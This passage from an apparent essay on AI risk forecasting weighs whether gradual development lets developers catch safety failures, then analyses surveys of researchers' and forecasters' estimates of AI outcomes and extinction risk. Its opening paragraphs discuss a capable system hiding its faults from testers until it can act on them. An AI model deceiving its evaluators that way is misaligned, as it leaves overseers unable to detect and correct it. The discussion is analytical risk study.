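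The usual reply is that development is gradual, so there will be no single first attempt. Companies release a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last. If safety methods start to fail, they should do so in small ways on a system that can do only limited damage, and developers can fix them before the next one. Barak expects warning signs of this kind. The strength of this argument depends on how quickly abilities grow. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* points out that a system able to take control before anyone could react would call for a very different approach from one that developed over decades.

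Small steps do not reduce the danger on their own. Suppose developers reach a dangerous level of capability in one leap, with a 40% chance that their safety methods fail. If they get there in ten steps instead, each with a 5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%,

so they are no better off if every failure is fatal. But if they can notice and repair nine failures out of ten, the chance of a fatal one falls to about 5%. The benefit of gradual development comes entirely from surviving the early failures and correcting them.

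Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers would get this benefit, because a system capable enough to be dangerous might hide its faults until it could act on them. Steinhardt's evidence that findings carry over from small systems to large ones does not resolve this doubt, since he makes an exception for systems that deceive their testers. But it does give developers a reason to look for early signs of deception in models that are still bad at it, as some current models are. Developers would also have to slow down when they found it, because a company that fixes the visible fault and releases the next model on schedule may only teach the model which faults its testers can see.

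## What surveyed researchers and forecasters expect

Several organisations have asked AI researchers and experienced forecasters how they expect advanced AI to turn out. On average, the researchers put about a third of the probability on extremely good or extremely bad results and two thirds on something in between. These numbers are not very stable, because rewording a question can double an estimate or move a predicted date by almost 70 years.

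### Five possible outcomes

The most detailed results come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). In October 2023, the survey team emailed researchers who had published in any of six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and offered them $50 to take part. The invitation reached 18,459 people, and 2,778 of them (15%) answered at least one question.

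Almost all respondents answered a question about how good or bad advanced AI would be for humanity in the long run. They had to assume that unaided machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls "high-level machine intelligence". They then divided 100% probability among five descriptions of its impact, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists the results. The 2019 figures in the table come from a survey of 524 researchers by Zhang and others, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite in the 2025 journal version of the paper.

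| Long-run impact | Median, 2019 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 23% |
| On balance good | 27% | 25% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 16% | 20% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 2% | 5% | 9% |

In 2023, the two extreme options received 32% on average and the three middle options 68%. The average forecast has one peak, at "on balance good", so researchers as a group do not expect the outcome to be either extremely good or extremely bad. But the single peak may partly reflect the labels, because respondents were not told where "on balance good" ends and "extremely good" begins. Someone who used MacAskill's scale might rate both outcomes close to zero.

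The 32% average reflects uncertainty among most researchers more than a split between a third who are certain of an extreme outcome and others who are certain there won't be one. About 64% gave some probability to both extremes, although an answer of 1% for each would count. Stronger evidence is that 48% of those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one, and 59% of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

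The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, while the median stayed at 5%. It is unclear whether researchers became less worried. Their average answer to a direct question about extinction hardly changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%, but only 149 people answered that question in 2022. The clearest change over a longer period is in the median for "extremely good", which fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and was still 10% in 2023.

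### Fast progress and middling value

The survey also asked each of three smaller groups a different question about an intelligence explosion. The first group read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Of the 299 people who judged it, 29% thought it was probably right, 24% gave it about even odds and 47% thought it was probably wrong.

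The second group assumed that high-level machine intelligence exists and estimated the chance that technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. Its median estimates were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The third group estimated the chance of machines becoming vastly better than people at every profession. Its median estimates were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. These answers have barely changed since 2016.

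Nearly everyone in these groups would also have answered the question about the five outcomes. The typical researcher therefore expects technology to advance about ten times faster within a generation after machines surpass people at every task, yet researchers on average put most of the probability on an outcome that is neither extremely good nor extremely bad. A forecast of "on balance good" therefore doesn't imply that AI will be an ordinary technology. Researchers may think the world can change enormously without becoming much better or worse, or they may not have compared their two answers.

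Economists seem to expect much more moderate outcomes. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found that economists forecast growth of about 3.5% in 2050 even if AI progress is very rapid. This gap may be due more to differences in the questions asked than to differences between professions. On an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasts by economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists differed significantly in only 8% of comparisons, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. Technology can also improve faster than the economy grows if bottlenecks limit growth.

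### Direct questions about extinction

AI Impacts also gave each person one of three questions about extinction. The table compares the answers with those for the "extremely bad" option in the question about five outcomes:

| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median | Mean | Share who gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
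| Chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Chance that the impact is "extremely bad" | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The second figure is higher than the first, although it should not be, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. Perhaps it is higher because the second question names a cause, as in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with the invasion of Poland. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but at least one of the averages must be a poor guide to what researchers as a whole believe.

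The last row shows that researchers gave a higher average probability to extinction or disempowerment (16%) than to all extremely bad outcomes (9%), even though the survey gives extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Some may think that humanity could lose control of its future without this being extremely bad. A simpler explanation is that people who have to divide 100% among five options tend to give something to each, which leaves less for the worst one. The average probability of disaster therefore depends on how the question is asked.

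In a 2023 study by Karger and others, cited by Grace and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was worded. Those who were shown the odds of other unlikely events as examples gave much lower estimates. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million.

Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers' estimates would vary as much, because researchers are used to working with numbers. They also note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, so further thought might not lower them drastically. This second reason is weak, since people who already consider a risk serious are more likely to spend time thinking about it. Showing AI researchers the same examples would be a better test.

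The forecast dates also depend on how the question is worded. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but for every *occupation* it didn't reach 50% until 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ by 69 years. The people asked about occupations had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which might have made full automation seem further off.

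The word "catastrophe" also makes surveys hard to compare. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, more than 270 experts estimated for the MIT AI Risk Initiative that there was a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years unless developers add more safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Humanity could recover from either, so the 10% is not an estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe.

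### The survey of December 2024

AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main figures. About 10% of the 19,874 researchers invited replied, and the analysis covered 1,580 of them. The forecast year for a 50% chance that machines can do every task moved earlier, to 2042, and the forecast year for the same chance that they can do every occupation moved earlier, to 2098.

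On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The mean is the better measure of how much opinion moved, because the median could double without many people changing their minds. Respondents tend to give round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and in 2023, 47% of them had already answered 10% or more. The median would reach 10% once that share passed one half.

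Researchers also disagreed about what pace of AI progress would be best given these risks. About 34% would be most optimistic about the future if AI progressed faster over the next five years, and another 34% if it progressed more slowly. Extinction was not their most common concern. While 83% thought AI's ability to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 43% thought the same about AI causing a catastrophe. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. These results don't contradict the extinction estimates, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

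### The Technological Richter Scale

The AI Impacts question about five outcomes measures value. To measure size, the Forecasting Research Institute uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their broad effect on society. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel to divide their probability among the levels AI might reach by 2040. It published the averages for levels 8, 9 and 10, and the rest must belong to the lower levels:

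| Level | Silver's description | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or lower | Technology of the decade, or less | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Level 8 roughly matches what Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call transformative AI, and levels 9 and 10 match Open Philanthropy's stricter definition. The experts therefore gave about equal odds to AI having an effect like electricity's, an effect at least as large as the agricultural revolution's, or a smaller effect than either, by a date only 14 years away.

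Forecasts of the most likely level have also risen since the summer of 2025. Among experts who answered both times, the share who chose level 8 rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters rose from level 7 to level 8 by 2026.

The experts apparently think AI could have such large effects without outperforming nearly all professionals. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, under a demanding definition that covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and a 25% chance that, if this happened, it would happen by 2039. Multiplying the two gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, compared with the 35% for levels 9 and 10 for 2040. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because it sets medians against averages.

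The scale does not distinguish good effects from bad ones. An AI that permanently ended poverty and one that killed everyone would both belong at level 10. A high level also does not imply sudden change or a loss of control, so Narayanan could expect AI to reach level 9 eventually and still call it a normal technology.

In the same survey, superforecasters expected slightly smaller effects than experts but were more optimistic about them. About 70% thought AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. So we can't convert the 11% for level 10 into a probability of disaster, or combine it with AI Impacts' figures for extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. To learn whether people expect larger effects to be more polarised, researchers would have to ask the same people how large the effects will be and how good or bad.

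### A share of votes reported as a probability

The institute had also asked its panel about three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute first reported that experts gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%.

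Readers pointed out that the question had not asked for probabilities. It asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario was the closest match to reality. These can be very different numbers. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 17% to choose the rapid scenario even if it doesn't. The share she should predict is

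0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 17% ≈ 23%,

which is more than twice her probability. The two numbers would be certain to match only if she expected the whole panel to judge correctly what had happened. Even a true probability would refer to the rapid scenario being the closest of the three, which could be the case if only part of it came true.

The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The question is still useful because it gives forecasters something they can check in 2030. But it doesn't measure how likely experts thought rapid progress was, so quoting the original figure as a probability repeats the mistake that the institute corrected.

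### Who answers

About 85% of the researchers who received the 2023 survey did not reply. If they were less worried than those who did, the survey's average probabilities for bad outcomes are too high. For example, respondents gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 9%. If the others would have given it an average of 5%, the average for everyone would be 5.6%.

The bias may not be large, because the invitations described the subject only vaguely and the payment gave people with no strong opinion a reason to reply. AI Impacts also found that seniority made little difference. Among all respondents, 58% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations, though the figure fell to 48% among those with at least 20 years in their field. These checks can't rule out a difference between people who reply to surveys and equally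 senior people who don't.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard event about AI risk where attendees answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' general question about extinction. Before the event began, their average estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. Part of the gap may come from the two years between the surveys and from changes to the question, but the most likely reason for most of it is that worried people are more inclined to attend such an event.

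Different kinds of experts also disagree about the risk of extinction. In the forecasting tournament of 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. Specialists know the arguments best, but people who find the arguments convincing are also more likely to become specialists. Superforecasters have better records on ordinary questions, though they have since underestimated how well AI would perform on tests.

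Surveys of the public differ even when surveys of experts agree. According to Portfolio, a Pew survey in 2025 found that 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The institute's experts answered almost the same way a year later, but 42% of its public panel expected a positive effect. That panel is weighted to match the population, but it consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier research, and weighting can correct for age or education but not for an interest in forecasting.

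AI Impacts' surveys probably under-represent the companies building the most advanced AI, because these companies publish less at academic conferences than they used to. Interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research fill some of this gap. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in these interviews Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety researchers are over-represented among them.

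### What an average can hide

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines from January 2024 saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The median answer was 5%, but nearly half of the researchers gave at least 10%, so the headlines could easily mislead readers into thinking that most answers were close to 5%.

Answers to the later survey varied widely. The average across its three extinction questions was 18.2%, but about 49% of researchers gave less than 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. If the first group averaged 3% and the researchers in between averaged 14%, the most worried quarter would have to average about 51%. Few researchers in any group would then hold a view close to the overall average.

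Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a small October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews, in which 9.7% of 103 researchers expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative. That figure is a share of researchers, whereas the similar 9% figure from the 2023 AI Impacts survey is the average probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome. A researcher who gave disaster a 30% chance would raise the AI Impacts average, but might count as an optimist in the Cybernews poll.

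The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk that AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the risk at 60–80%. Others thought it was low and the evidence for it very weak, while a third group said that people know far too little to make an estimate. An average of the estimates would leave out this third group, whose members might be the best judges of how reliable such estimates are.
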